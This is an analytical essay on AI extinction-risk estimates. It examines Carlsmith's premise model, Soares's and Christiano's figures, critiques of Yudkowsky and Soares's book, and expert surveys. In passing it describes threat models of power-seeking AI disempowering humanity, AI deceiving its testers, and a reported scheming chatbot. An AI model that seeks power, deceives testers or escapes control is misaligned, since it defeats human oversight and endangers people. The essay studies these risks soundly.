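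Collier's deepest objection is that the book is inconsistent, using evidence when it helps the argument and relying on pure reason when it doesn't. The book treats the fact that engineers grow AI systems as evidence that the systems' values will be strange. But Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would craft AI systems by hand. Back then he expected an AI's values to shift wildly as it improved itself, and if that is right, it hardly matters how anyone made the earlier versions. Yudkowsky has admitted that he was wrong to doubt neural networks, yet his conclusion didn't change. He could say that the outcome is easy to predict because many kinds of AI development lead to it, but his conclusion would also have stayed the same if he had settled on it before considering the evidence.

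### The charge that nobody can test it

Barnett and colleagues go further and call the theory unfalsifiable. Millions of people use AI systems every day, in situations the training never covered, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that language models are noisy evidence, because companies train them over and over to sound friendly. One could explain away anything like that, the critics say. If a colleague brings homemade cookies to the office, it *might* be a plot to poison everybody. (The critics have a stake in this. Their essay appeared on the site of their company, Mechanize, and opens by noting that some people think their work will destroy the world.)

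The cookie example is a little unfair, because nobody has put the colleague through millions of corrections designed to make him seem generous. If somebody had, the cookies would be weaker evidence. But the charge has force because Yudkowsky and Soares do count bad behaviour in their favour. Suppose the chance of seeing cases like the scheming Claude by now was 90% if their theory is true, and 60% if the rival theory, that it is easy to make AIs nice, is true. Seeing such cases should then multiply the odds on their theory by 90 ÷ 60, or 1.5, but a clean record would have multiplied those odds by 10 ÷ 40, or a quarter. These numbers are invented, but whatever the numbers are, if misbehaviour supports the theory, good behaviour has to count against it, at least a bit.

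Defenders of the pessimists can fairly reply that the general charge applies to both sides. Barnett and colleagues expect companies to notice problems with powerful AI and fix them in time, and nobody can test that before powerful AI exists either. Both camps roughly expect a friendly chatbot in 2026, so its existence is little evidence for either view. The pessimists did risk being proved wrong in their disagreement with people who thought human-level AI was impossible or centuries away, and they have done rather well in it so far. They have risked much less in their disagreement with people who expect equally powerful AI but no catastrophe.

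This is a reason not to dismiss the theory, but it doesn't justify 99% confidence. If neither side can test its forecast before the event, it is reasonable to be unsure, and extreme confidence is harder for either side to justify. Forecasts also tend to get worse the further ahead they reach, yet the pessimists claim to be able to predict the endpoint better than anything that happens on the way to it. Such exceptions exist, as the chess game shows, but this one would be more credible if the theory had already produced some surprising and correct predictions about AI. Apart from a few of Yudkowsky's bets, it predicts little that a gradualist wouldn't also expect.

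### Likely or nearly certain?

For everyone's death to be nearly certain once somebody builds a superintelligence with present methods, each of these has to be nearly certain, given the ones before it:

- The superintelligence has long-term aims of its own.
- Training misses every set of aims that would leave people alive.
- Nothing that people learn from weaker systems, or do with their help, fixes this in time.
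- The AI defeats whatever humans and other AIs do to stop it, and nobody survives.

If each has a probability of 99%, the chance that all four hold is 0.99⁴, or about 96%. At 95% each it is about 81%, and at 90% each about 66%. An overall figure of 99% needs an average of roughly 99.75% per premise. (Yudkowsky warns of a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which people chop a claim into many steps and give each one too low a probability. Four steps is not many, and 90% is not low.)

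The third premise looks the furthest from certain. It holds only if lessons from weaker systems are nearly useless, whether or not progress is abrupt, and Piper, Kraus, Collier, and Barnett and colleagues all challenge it. The second premise is also doubtful. In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say only that people rushing to build superintelligence are *unlikely* to hit the target, which is weaker than the title. Several of their own examples of a near miss also leave people alive. For instance, an AI that kept an edited version of humanity would cause an existential catastrophe without killing everyone.

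Proponents of this claim would probably object to multiplying at all, because they see many ways to fail and only one way to succeed. If alignment could fail in five independent ways, each with a 60% chance, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%, even though none of the five is close to certain.

The failures on Yudkowsky's list aren't independent, because many of them depend on the idea that methods which work on weak systems stop working on strong ones. Suppose someone is 80% sure of this idea and puts the chance of disaster at 99% if it is true and 30% if it is false. Their overall figure is 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 30%, or about 85%. To reach even 95%, they would have to be about 94% sure of the idea.

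A reader who finds most of the argument convincing can conclude that extinction is likely, but concluding that it is nearly certain would take unusual confidence in several disputed premises. Even *The title is reasonable*, which defends the book's title, was written by someone who thinks the title is probably true but is less confident than the book's authors. The difference matters less for policy than one might expect. Piper illustrates Yudkowsky's reasoning with a plane that has a 50-50 chance of crashing, which anyone would ground before calling in the engineers. By the same logic, an 85% chance of extinction would justify a ban on superintelligence about as well as a 99% chance does. The difference matters more for research, because someone who puts the chance at 99% will think most current safety work is hopeless.

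The condition in the thesis also makes it easier to be confident in. If engineers found a way to align superintelligence over the next ten years, Yudkowsky and Soares could say that the new methods were no longer "anything remotely like" today's. That would be a fair reading, but it means that a good outcome might not prove them wrong. Yudkowsky has sometimes dropped the condition. According to Kraus, he once told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Taken literally, this leaves a 0.5% chance for all other outcomes combined, including a treaty, a technical dead end, a friendly AI, and Roose dying of something else first. It may have been an offhand remark, but it is much harder to defend than the book's thesis.

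### Yampolskiy's 99.99%

Roman Yampolskiy's figure rests on the claim that controlling a superintelligence is impossible. This is a stronger claim than Yudkowsky's, who thinks people could solve the problem in months if they had the right textbook. If Yampolskiy is right, nobody will ever be able to write that textbook, and more time for research wouldn't help.

Whether an impossibility claim justifies an extreme probability depends on what is impossible. Computer scientists have proved that no program can find every bug in every other program, yet people still write software that works. Similarly, a proof that nobody can *guarantee* control of a superintelligence would not show how often control fails. Yampolskiy also has to show that losing control would lead to doom, since an AI that nobody controls might still leave people alone.

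A probability of 99% means odds of 99 to 1, and 99.99% means odds of 9,999 to 1. To go from the first to the second, Yampolskiy needs evidence that is about a hundred times more likely if he is right than if he is wrong, on top of whatever got him to 99%. A proof might be enough if it covered the machines that companies will build and what those machines would do once humans no longer controlled them.

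## Reading a probability estimate

An estimate of 5% or 10% can rest on reasoning as weak as that behind Yampolskiy's 99.99%, even though it sounds more sensible. Estimates are easiest to check when they include the reasoning behind them. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), which Joe Carlsmith wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, contains one of the most detailed examples. He put the chance that misaligned, power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%. He chose 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right.

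### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that have three abilities. They beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, persuasion or military strategy. They make and carry out plans. They also understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power over people. He calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. For the catastrophe to happen in the way he describes, six premises have to be true. He gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

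| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
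| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40% estimates lower the final probability the most. Carlsmith expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances. He was much less sure that it would be hard to build one that behaves well in the situations it actually meets, because ordinary testing should expose many bad systems before anyone releases them, unless they are actively deceiving the testers. The other 40% is the chance he gave that failures causing a trillion dollars of damage, or about six Hurricane Katrinas, would go on to end human control. Governments might respond to a disaster on that scale by passing laws or banning some systems. But he also thought that a world which had let things get that bad would be in serious trouble.

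Because the parts are visible, a reader can replace them. Carlsmith encourages people with other forecasts of AI progress to use their own numbers. Someone who now puts the first premise at 95% instead of 65% gets 7.5% overall. Treating the first two premises as certain gives about 10%, which is the chance of catastrophe once people can build APS systems and badly want to. This is the closest thing in the calculation to the conditional claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and it is a very long way from near-certainty. (The two still don't match exactly. An APS system need not be superintelligent, and an existential catastrophe need not kill anybody.)

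The answer also changes a lot when the probability of every premise changes slightly. If all six premises are 80% likely, the product is 26%. If each is 90% likely, which is not an extreme level of confidence in any one premise, the product is 53%, about ten times Carlsmith's answer. In his own tests, low inputs gave about 1% and high inputs about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

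Carlsmith does better on the hedging test than most sources. He warns that his picture of the risk feels like "a very specific way things could go", and that such visions of the future are usually wrong. He also says that the people he talks to most about AI risk mostly worry about it already, which probably biases him toward a higher estimate. He calls his 5% estimate unstable, and by May 2022 he had raised it to above 10%.

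### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks calculations like this one tend to come out too low because of the multiple-stage fallacy, which he named about ten years ago. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply to a more recent estimate, quotes his three explanations of how the fallacy happens.

One problem with multiplying the probabilities of several steps is that people don't adjust each estimate enough for the earlier steps having happened. Suppose a bag holds six balls, which are either all red or all blue, with an equal chance of each. The probability of drawing six red balls is 50%. Someone who gives each ball a 50% chance of being red will multiply the six figures and get less than 2%. The multiplication is correct, but the last five figures should be 100%, because if the first ball is red, the rest must be red too.

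People also dislike giving extreme probabilities. If a claim is 90% likely and someone divides it into six steps, the steps have to average more than 98% each for the product to be 90%. Many people would feel more comfortable saying 95% for each step, which gives a product of 74%. Lastly, people forget that the conclusion could be true even if one of the listed steps is false, because there may be other routes to the same outcome.

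None of this makes the method invalid. For three steps A, B and C, the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B),

and it holds for any number of steps, provided that each probability really is conditional on all the earlier ones. Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional in form. What a reader needs to check is whether he fully imagined the worlds they describe. By the fifth premise, companies have deployed dangerous systems, any warnings have failed to stop them, and the damage has passed a trillion dollars. People in that world have already shown that they are bad at controlling AI, so 40% for the final loss of control may be too low. It is hard to say by how much, because a huge disaster is also the thing most likely to make them change course.

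Carlsmith had already listed much the same three worries himself. He treats the product of his probabilities as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for the routes it leaves out. He also redid the calculation with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits this is a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises and had tried to keep his answers consistent. But he makes the good point that a person who forecasts the conclusion directly can just as easily overlook how many separate things have to happen first.

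Splitting a question up can also push the answer the other way. *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* imagines asking whether humanity will survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a hundred years. A cautious-sounding 99% chance of survival for each year produces a 63% chance that superintelligence kills everyone at some point in that period. Because the choice of steps can change the result so much, it is worth checking whether another reasonable way of dividing the question gives a similar answer.

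### Why Soares gets 77%

Nate Soares used Carlsmith's shorter version to explain his own view in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, which also includes Carlsmith's replies.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 85% | 1.3 |
| Building safe ones is much harder than building unsafe ones that look attractive to use | 35% | 95% | 2.7 |
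| The unsafe ones disempower humanity, and this is an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% | 4.8 |
| All three | 5% | 77% | 17 |

Soares thought even 77% was probably a bit low, partly because he hadn't allowed properly for the multiple-stage fallacy. The fallacy can't explain much of the gap between the two men's estimates, though, because they multiplied probabilities for the same three steps. The gap comes mostly from their different views about AI. Their estimates differ least on when it will arrive, which is the subject people argue about most often, and by the largest ratio on what happens after somebody deploys a misaligned system.

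Soares believes that an AI mainly needs very good thinking to defeat humanity. Like Yudkowsky, he gives the example of microscopic machines that kill everyone at once. He also expects dangerous abilities to arrive suddenly, because an AI that has worked out 90% of how such machines would function can't build ones that are 90% as effective.

Carlsmith wasn't sure about that. The first planes flew only a few hundred feet, and it took time before planes could cross the Atlantic. Similarly, an AI that could *almost* build such machines might already do some impressive things. He added that it is harder to describe how a sudden takeover would happen without nanotechnology, biotechnology and virtually unlimited hacking. But he found another of Soares's examples more convincing: 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers can achieve things that a million hours of work by six-year-olds cannot.

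A reader choosing between 5% and 77% can therefore start by asking how much an AI could do through better thinking before people or other AIs stopped it. Soares's confidence also depends on time. Most of his hope came from the possibility that humanity has longer than he expects, and he would give much better odds if human-level AI came after 2070.

### The argument over 2.6%

The same dispute came up again over Yudkowsky and Soares's book. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it and put the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%. *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* quotes the five safeguards he hopes for, each with its chance of working if the earlier ones have failed. Perhaps nobody will ever build superintelligent agents (10%), or ordinary training will make them safe enough (70%). If not, researchers may find better methods (70%),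 people may shut the AI down after some near misses (60%), or it may turn out to be unable to defeat humanity (20%). A catastrophe requires all five to fail:

90% × 30% × 30% × 40% × 80% = 2.6%.

He doesn't find this reassuring. He thinks it makes a person much likelier to die because of misaligned superintelligence than in a car accident.

Bentham's Bulldog denied committing the multiple-stage fallacy, because he had explicitly assumed at each stage that the previous safeguards had failed. He contrasted his stages with those in a forecast about Donald Trump, where passing the first three would have made it very likely that Trump passed them all. But an alignment researcher who replied to him, and who is about as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares, thinks it isn't enough to say that a number is conditional. Bentham's Bulldog also wrote of taking "the outside view" on each step, by which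 he seems to mean being generally uncertain about anything controversial. Such general uncertainty is a poor guide to a conditional probability, which concerns one specific kind of world.

This criticism seems right. If ordinary training has failed to make AI safe, that is evidence that alignment is hard, so better methods are less likely to work than they seemed beforehand. A reader can test how much this matters by assuming that, in such a world, better methods have only a 40% chance of success and people have only a 40% chance of shutting the AI down in time. The product rises to 7.8%, three times the original figure, even with the optimistic 70% for ordinary training unchanged. Bentham's Bulldog could answer that he had already made this adjustment, but then he must have started out extremely hopeful about both better methods and a timely shutdown.

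The critic also lists routes to disaster that the five stages omit. People might misuse an AI that does exactly what they want, one rogue system might hold humanity hostage while all the others behave as intended, or humans might slowly lose control as they compete to keep up. But the 2.6% was not meant to cover misuse, to which Bentham's Bulldog gives a separate 8%. His total for AI catastrophe is over 10%, so quoting 2.6% as his p(doom) leaves out about three-quarters of it.

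The critic also objects that the 10% chance that nobody builds superintelligence includes the possibility of a global ban. This matters for policy, since a forecast that is low partly because people might take a precaution is not a reason to skip the precaution. It has little effect on the arithmetic, because leaving out this safeguard entirely raises the total only to 2.9%.

Their deepest disagreement is about how to interpret today's models. Bentham's Bulldog called them "nice and friendly". The critic replied that several chatbots have behaved antisocially, and that even the best-behaved look friendly mostly because they are too weak to do real harm. In conversation, Bentham's Bulldog conceded that it was more accurate to call the models not "agentic" than nice, meaning that they didn't pursue goals independently. That concession should lower his 70% estimate for ordinary training, because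 friendly chatbots were part of his evidence for it. But none of this supports near-certainty of doom. Even the critic thinks that non-experts who become as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares after reading their book are probably making a mistake.

### What "50/50" leaves out

Forecasters can also divide an estimate by outcome instead of by cause. People often quote Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop training AI on human feedback, as putting the chance of doom at 50/50. In a 2023 post he gave a more careful list of estimates, which *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces. By "powerful AI" he means AI that makes human labour obsolete.

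| Outcome | Probability | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% | 15% from AI that humans build, 7% from smarter AI that those systems build later |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% from a takeover, 9% from other causes, such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% from a takeover, 9% from the other deaths, 15% in other ways, such as a permanent dystopia |

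The 46% in the last row rounds to 50/50. Outcomes without an AI takeover make up more than half of that probability, and so do outcomes in which most humans are still alive after ten years. Christiano puts the probability that most people die in a takeover at 11%, so anyone who takes "50/50" to mean machines killing everybody overstates his estimate more than fourfold. The ten years start whenever someone builds powerful AI, so comparing these figures with Hubinger's 10% by 2036 requires a guess about when powerful AI will be built.

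The probabilities of outcomes that can't happen together add, while those of successive steps multiply. Adding therefore risks the reverse of the multiple-stage fallacy, because someone who lists enough bad futures and gives each a few per cent can reach a very high total. Christiano avoids double counting, since deaths in a takeover enter his 46% only once, but the boundaries between outcomes are debatable. One commenter asked how to classify an immortal dictator whose tyranny lasts a thousand years and then ends, which would be neither a good future nor an irreversibly bad one.

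Christiano called these numbers best guesses and didn't claim to have a model that produces them. He told readers to treat them as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 50% one day and 33% or 66% the next.

### Do such numbers mean anything?

It is reasonable to ask how informative an expert's estimate is if it can double overnight. In a July 2025 interview transcribed by Digital Watch, Hinton called his own figures "all just gut feelings". *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that he told the BBC in September 2026 that 10% was "not unreasonable" but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), he also said in the BBC interview that it would be silly to put the risk at only 1%.

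These remarks are in some tension, because if nobody can estimate the risk, it isn't obvious why 1% is silly. Hinton may mean that 1% implies 99% confidence that things will be fine, which is a strong claim about a technology nobody understands. But ignorance alone can't justify 10%, because most of the strange ways the world might end deserve far less than 1%, even though nobody can rule them all out. Giving AI a higher probability requires a reason to think this particular disaster could happen, and the mechanism test is a way to look for one.

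Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, called such forecasts "hurtful", according to Scribner's *Enough predictions* (2026). According to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), he also complained that Hinton's number rests on neither science nor research, and that a scientist saying it doesn't make it scientific. Huang has an obvious interest, because he sells the hardware that AI companies depend on, but his complaint is largely correct. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from records of many other houses, and an engineer can calculate the strength of a bridge from well-tested physics. Forecasters have no comparable records or well-tested theory for estimating the risk of human extinction by AI.

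Hinton replied that he wasn't predicting anything and only wanted to convey that the risk was real and serious. Nobody would get into a car, he said, after hearing that it had a 10% chance of rolling over. This defends the number as a warning rather than as a measurement. It works only if the listener has some reason to believe the warning, since a passenger would want to know where the 10% came from. (He would probably also want to find out before the car set off.)

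Harford, an economist and journalist, objects that nobody can usefully wait to see whether a forecast of everyone's death is right, which is also why such forecasts do badly on the betting test. He suspects that people often exchange p(doom) figures as small talk or to get attention. He also argues that even an accurate number may not help. Planners at a mainframe company once carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, but didn't think seriously about whether that power would be in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles. They could have forecast the total correctly and still made the wrong decisions.

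The usual reply to people who refuse to give a number is that they still have to decide what to do. Carlsmith writes that our actions often express "bets" about the future even when we make no explicit forecast. Suppose that delaying a dangerous kind of AI would do the world 1 unit of harm, that a catastrophe would do 50, and that the delay would halve the chance of a catastrophe. The delay is worthwhile if that chance would otherwise be above 4%, because halving a 4% chance of 50 units of harm prevents 1 unit on average. A government that accepts these figures and rejects the delay is acting as if the chance were below 4%, even if it never states a number.

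This calculation shows that decisions imply probabilities, but not that anyone's stated probability is reliable enough to base them on. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% is just above the 4% threshold, but his full range runs from 1% to 40%, so the 5% alone doesn't settle the question. A government can still use the calculation to see which disagreements are worth resolving. It matters whether the risk is 1% or 10%, because the decision changes at 4%, but any estimate between 10% and 40% leads to the same decision.

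Hinton clearly thinks the risk is high enough to act on. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he has joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI. But his estimate of 10% to 20% has no separate steps that a doubter could dispute, so readers can only decide whether to trust his judgement.

Harford's example of the mainframe planners is a better argument against a bare number than against an estimate that shows its parts. Carlsmith's premises describe what kind of AI would be dangerous, why people would build it, and how they would lose control of it. Other researchers can look for evidence on one premise at a time. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches his premises to closely related claims, such as that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use, and that some misaligned ones will seek power.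 Evidence that changed the probability of one premise would change the total by a definite amount.

Giving each premise its own probability also determines how the overall estimate should change if things go badly. Suppose that in 2040 misaligned APS systems seek power and do a trillion dollars of damage. The first four premises would then be true, and anyone still using Carlsmith's original figures would have to raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2070 from 5% to 38%, the product of the 40% and 95% he gave the last two premises. Hinton would presumably become more worried too, but nobody could tell from his estimate of 10% to 20% how much more.

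## Reading a survey of experts

A survey collects hundreds or thousands of estimates like Hinton's, usually without the reasoning that makes Carlsmith's easy to check, so readers have to examine the survey itself. It helps to ask, in order, who received the questions, who answered, exactly how the questions were worded, how much the answers varied, and what the headline number leaves out.

### Who received the questions, and who answered

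*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a poll of the audience at an event at Harvard University. Before the event, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was around 50%. The pollsters had adapted the question from a survey of AI researchers, whose median was 5%. They changed the wording slightly, and AI advanced a lot in the more than two years between the polls. Still, much of the tenfold gap probably arose because the audience had chosen to attend.

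The survey of researchers is the best known in the field. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has led it four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round. Grace's team wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year, and 2,778 answered. The invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress". People were invited because they had published papers on AI, not because they were worried about it, so they know how AI works but aren't necessarily good at forecasting, politics or war.

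Only 15% of those invited to take part in Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) did so. A commenter objected that many researchers aren't very concerned about AI risk, and that these people may not have opened the survey. If so, the results would overstate how worried AI researchers are.

Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that a 15% response rate is normal for a survey of this size. About 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit in disgust when extinction came up. Her best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These respondents are unlikely to have taken the survey out of concern about AI risk.

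These checks deal well with the suspicion that AI safety enthusiasts produced the result. They are less effective at detecting a shortage of respondents who scorn the topic. A researcher who has thought about extinction, finds the idea silly and deletes emails from AI Impacts doesn't show up in any of them. In 2024 Grace gave non-respondents a link to explain why they hadn't taken part. Twelve did, and two of them said they feared consequences of such research, such as attention to long-term risks at the expense of present ones. She thinks such people are too few to matter, which may well be true but is hard to prove when 85% of the field hasn't responded.

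The bias could also be in the opposite direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Grace found that people with a first degree from Asia were less likely to respond, and that those who did gave higher estimates of the risk.

Her best reply also has a cost. If people who can barely remember thinking about the subject give the same 5% as everyone else, it is hard to argue that the 5% comes from their expertise. Much of it must be a first guess. (Respondents who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher figures, so at least the guess survives some reflection.)

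### How the wording changes the answer

AI Impacts split its respondents at random and gave each group a different version of the extinction question.

| Event whose probability respondents gave | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
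| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The median in the last row is twice the median in the first, even though the last row describes a narrower event. Extinction caused by a failure to control advanced AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so it can't be more likely. Mentioning a loss of control probably made the disaster easier to imagine. This supports critics who complain about leading wording, though both versions produced a small but serious risk, far from certainty.

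Wording had a much bigger effect on forecasts of when AI would arrive. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others about every *occupation*, and the 50% date moved to 2116. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, and Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the 69-year gap.

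The most extreme case comes from a related study of college graduates. Their estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower when they were first shown the odds of some unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning, and then asked to answer in the form "1 in X". People may therefore write "5%" when they mean "very unlikely", though Grace doubts this. She says that someone who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to give a whole number would write 0 or 1, and that it is hard to see how they would get to 5. She adds that only one study has found the effect, and that AI researchers are more used to numbers than most people. These are fair points, but they don't show that a researcher who writes 5% could tell it apart from 2% or 10%.

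People can also distort a survey's result when they retell it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recalls the headlines of January 2024, which were all variations on researchers seeing a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. But all three versions of the question also covered permanent disempowerment, which might leave everyone alive. Grace herself lists this among the survey's weaknesses, because she can't tell how much of the 5% is for literal extinction. Some written comments suggest that it is a small part.

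The wording of the questions also makes it hard to tell whether researchers have become more worried. AI Impacts published its 2024 round in September 2026. Alexander (2026) reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that 1,580 researchers took part and that over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, so the median must be at least 10%. If that figure comes from the plain question in the first row, the median has at least doubled since 2023. If it comes from the question about losing control, little or nothing has changed, because 51% of respondents gave at least 10% on that question in 2023. Alexander doesn't say which question it was. He says current numbers would probably be higher, which is only a guess, but a reasonable one because the answers were about two years old when published.

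### What the median hides

An invented example shows how a median of 5% can go with a mean of 16%. Ten researchers answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 16.3%, almost exactly as in the real survey. The two highest answers account for nearly three-quarters of the mean. If both had been 11%, the mean would be 6.5% and the median would still be 5%.

The median is the answer given by the researcher in the middle. The mean is the probability you would get, on average, by picking a respondent at random and adopting that person's view, so it makes sense for a reader who thinks any of them might be right. Neither is the one correct figure, and a newspaper can choose whichever suits its story, so it's worth looking for both.

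The real answers were about as scattered as the invented ones. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. (The 38% comes from a fourth question, about "extremely bad" outcomes of human-level AI in general.) About 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. 35% said slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster progress would.

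This spread of answers is probably the survey's most useful result. Grace and colleagues infer from it that there is no strong evidence, understood by all the experts, that a catastrophe is certain or that it is implausible. If a decisive argument existed, we would expect the people who know the technology best to have found it and started to agree. Anyone who says extinction is obviously coming, or obviously absurd, has to explain why so many of these experts don't see it.

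A survey can also settle arguments about who is worried. Some people who work in AI do take the danger seriously, though it used to be common to say that none did. Grace points out that this claim would be reassuring if it were true. Alexander uses the 2024 round to argue against the theory that the companies' warnings are marketing. Most of the respondents were academics with no company affiliation, and about as many of them as before, or more, gave AI at least a 10% chance of ending in disaster. This is good evidence against the theory, though it can't show whether the respondents are right about the risk.

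### Do experts forecast well?

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that subject experts often forecast badly, and that the ones they surveyed have no known special skill at it. The 2022 survey's forecast was a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2060. A year later, the date was 2047. A forecast that could move 13 years in one year wasn't very solid, even though researchers had good reason to change their minds after the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

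The standard defence of surveying experts is that the average of many poor guesses can be quite good. That works when people's mistakes cancel out, but not when they share a mistake because they read the same papers or the same question misled them. Grace also argues, much as Carlsmith does, that policy decisions are bets on somebody's guess anyway. She thinks the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than those of whichever official is in charge.

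The Forecasting Research Institute designed its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to improve on plain surveys. Its 169 participants included experts on AI and other dangers, and superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and tried to persuade one another before giving their final numbers. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For AI killing more than a tenth of humanity, the medians were 12% for AI experts and about 2% for superforecasters.

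After months of argument, the experts were roughly six to eight times as worried as the superforecasters. Perhaps the superforecasters didn't understand AI well enough, or the people who become experts on AI's dangers are those who already expect it to be dangerous. We can't tell from the tournament which explanation is right.

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly forecasts from 339 experts whom the organisers chose from industry, academia and elsewhere. Choosing the experts avoids relying on whoever feels like answering, but the results depend more on the organisers' choices. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the ninth wave, from May and June 2026, in which experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10%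 of the people alive within a five-year period. Their median estimates depended heavily on how fast AI improves before 2030.

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These are conditional probabilities, so it would be wrong to quote either "2%" or "10%" as the experts' view of AI risk. An overall figure also depends on how likely each scenario is. Someone who thought the two equally likely, and ignored everything in between, would get 6% by 2100. The bottom row matters most to someone who thinks AI is already more than a "capable assistant".

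The survey also doesn't establish that experts have become less worried since 2022, when the tournament's figure for a catastrophe of this size was 12%. The panel contains different people, and nobody told the 2022 experts how fast to assume AI would improve.

### Why another panel arrived at 21% by 2030

The MIT and Queensland survey's 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 looks far more alarming. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The 21.5% covers harm from dangerous AI capabilities and assumes that organisations and governments take no additional measures against AI risks. The panel gave 21% for cyberattacks and weapons. The Forecasting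 Research Institute's experts gave 1% for the same year, even assuming rapid progress.

Most of the gap comes from different definitions of "catastrophic". The institute's definition requires around 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues required more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion of damage, or an intangible harm of similar weight, such as a global loss of privacy or a worldwide collapse of democracy.

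The $100 billion threshold is easy to reach. The scale describes it as "economic collapse", but it is less than a thousandth of what the world economy produces in a year. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. At that rate, losses would exceed $100 billion in five years. Only some of this crime involves AI, and Saeri and colleagues may have had a single disaster in mind, but an expert could reasonably have counted losses that build up gradually. In their pilot, they set the threshold at $10 billion, but had to raise it because some risks already do more damage than that every year.

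The institute's panel also answered a question about a smaller event, which makes a better comparison. Experts gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. They gave a one-in-four chance that the event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2031. Multiplying these gives about 16% (or 25%, if the institute meant the one-in-four as an overall chance). That is fairly close to 21%, even though the same experts gave the much larger catastrophe a chance of at most 1%. Superforecasters put the smaller event at 70% by 2050, higher than the experts did, so they do not simply dismiss every AI risk.

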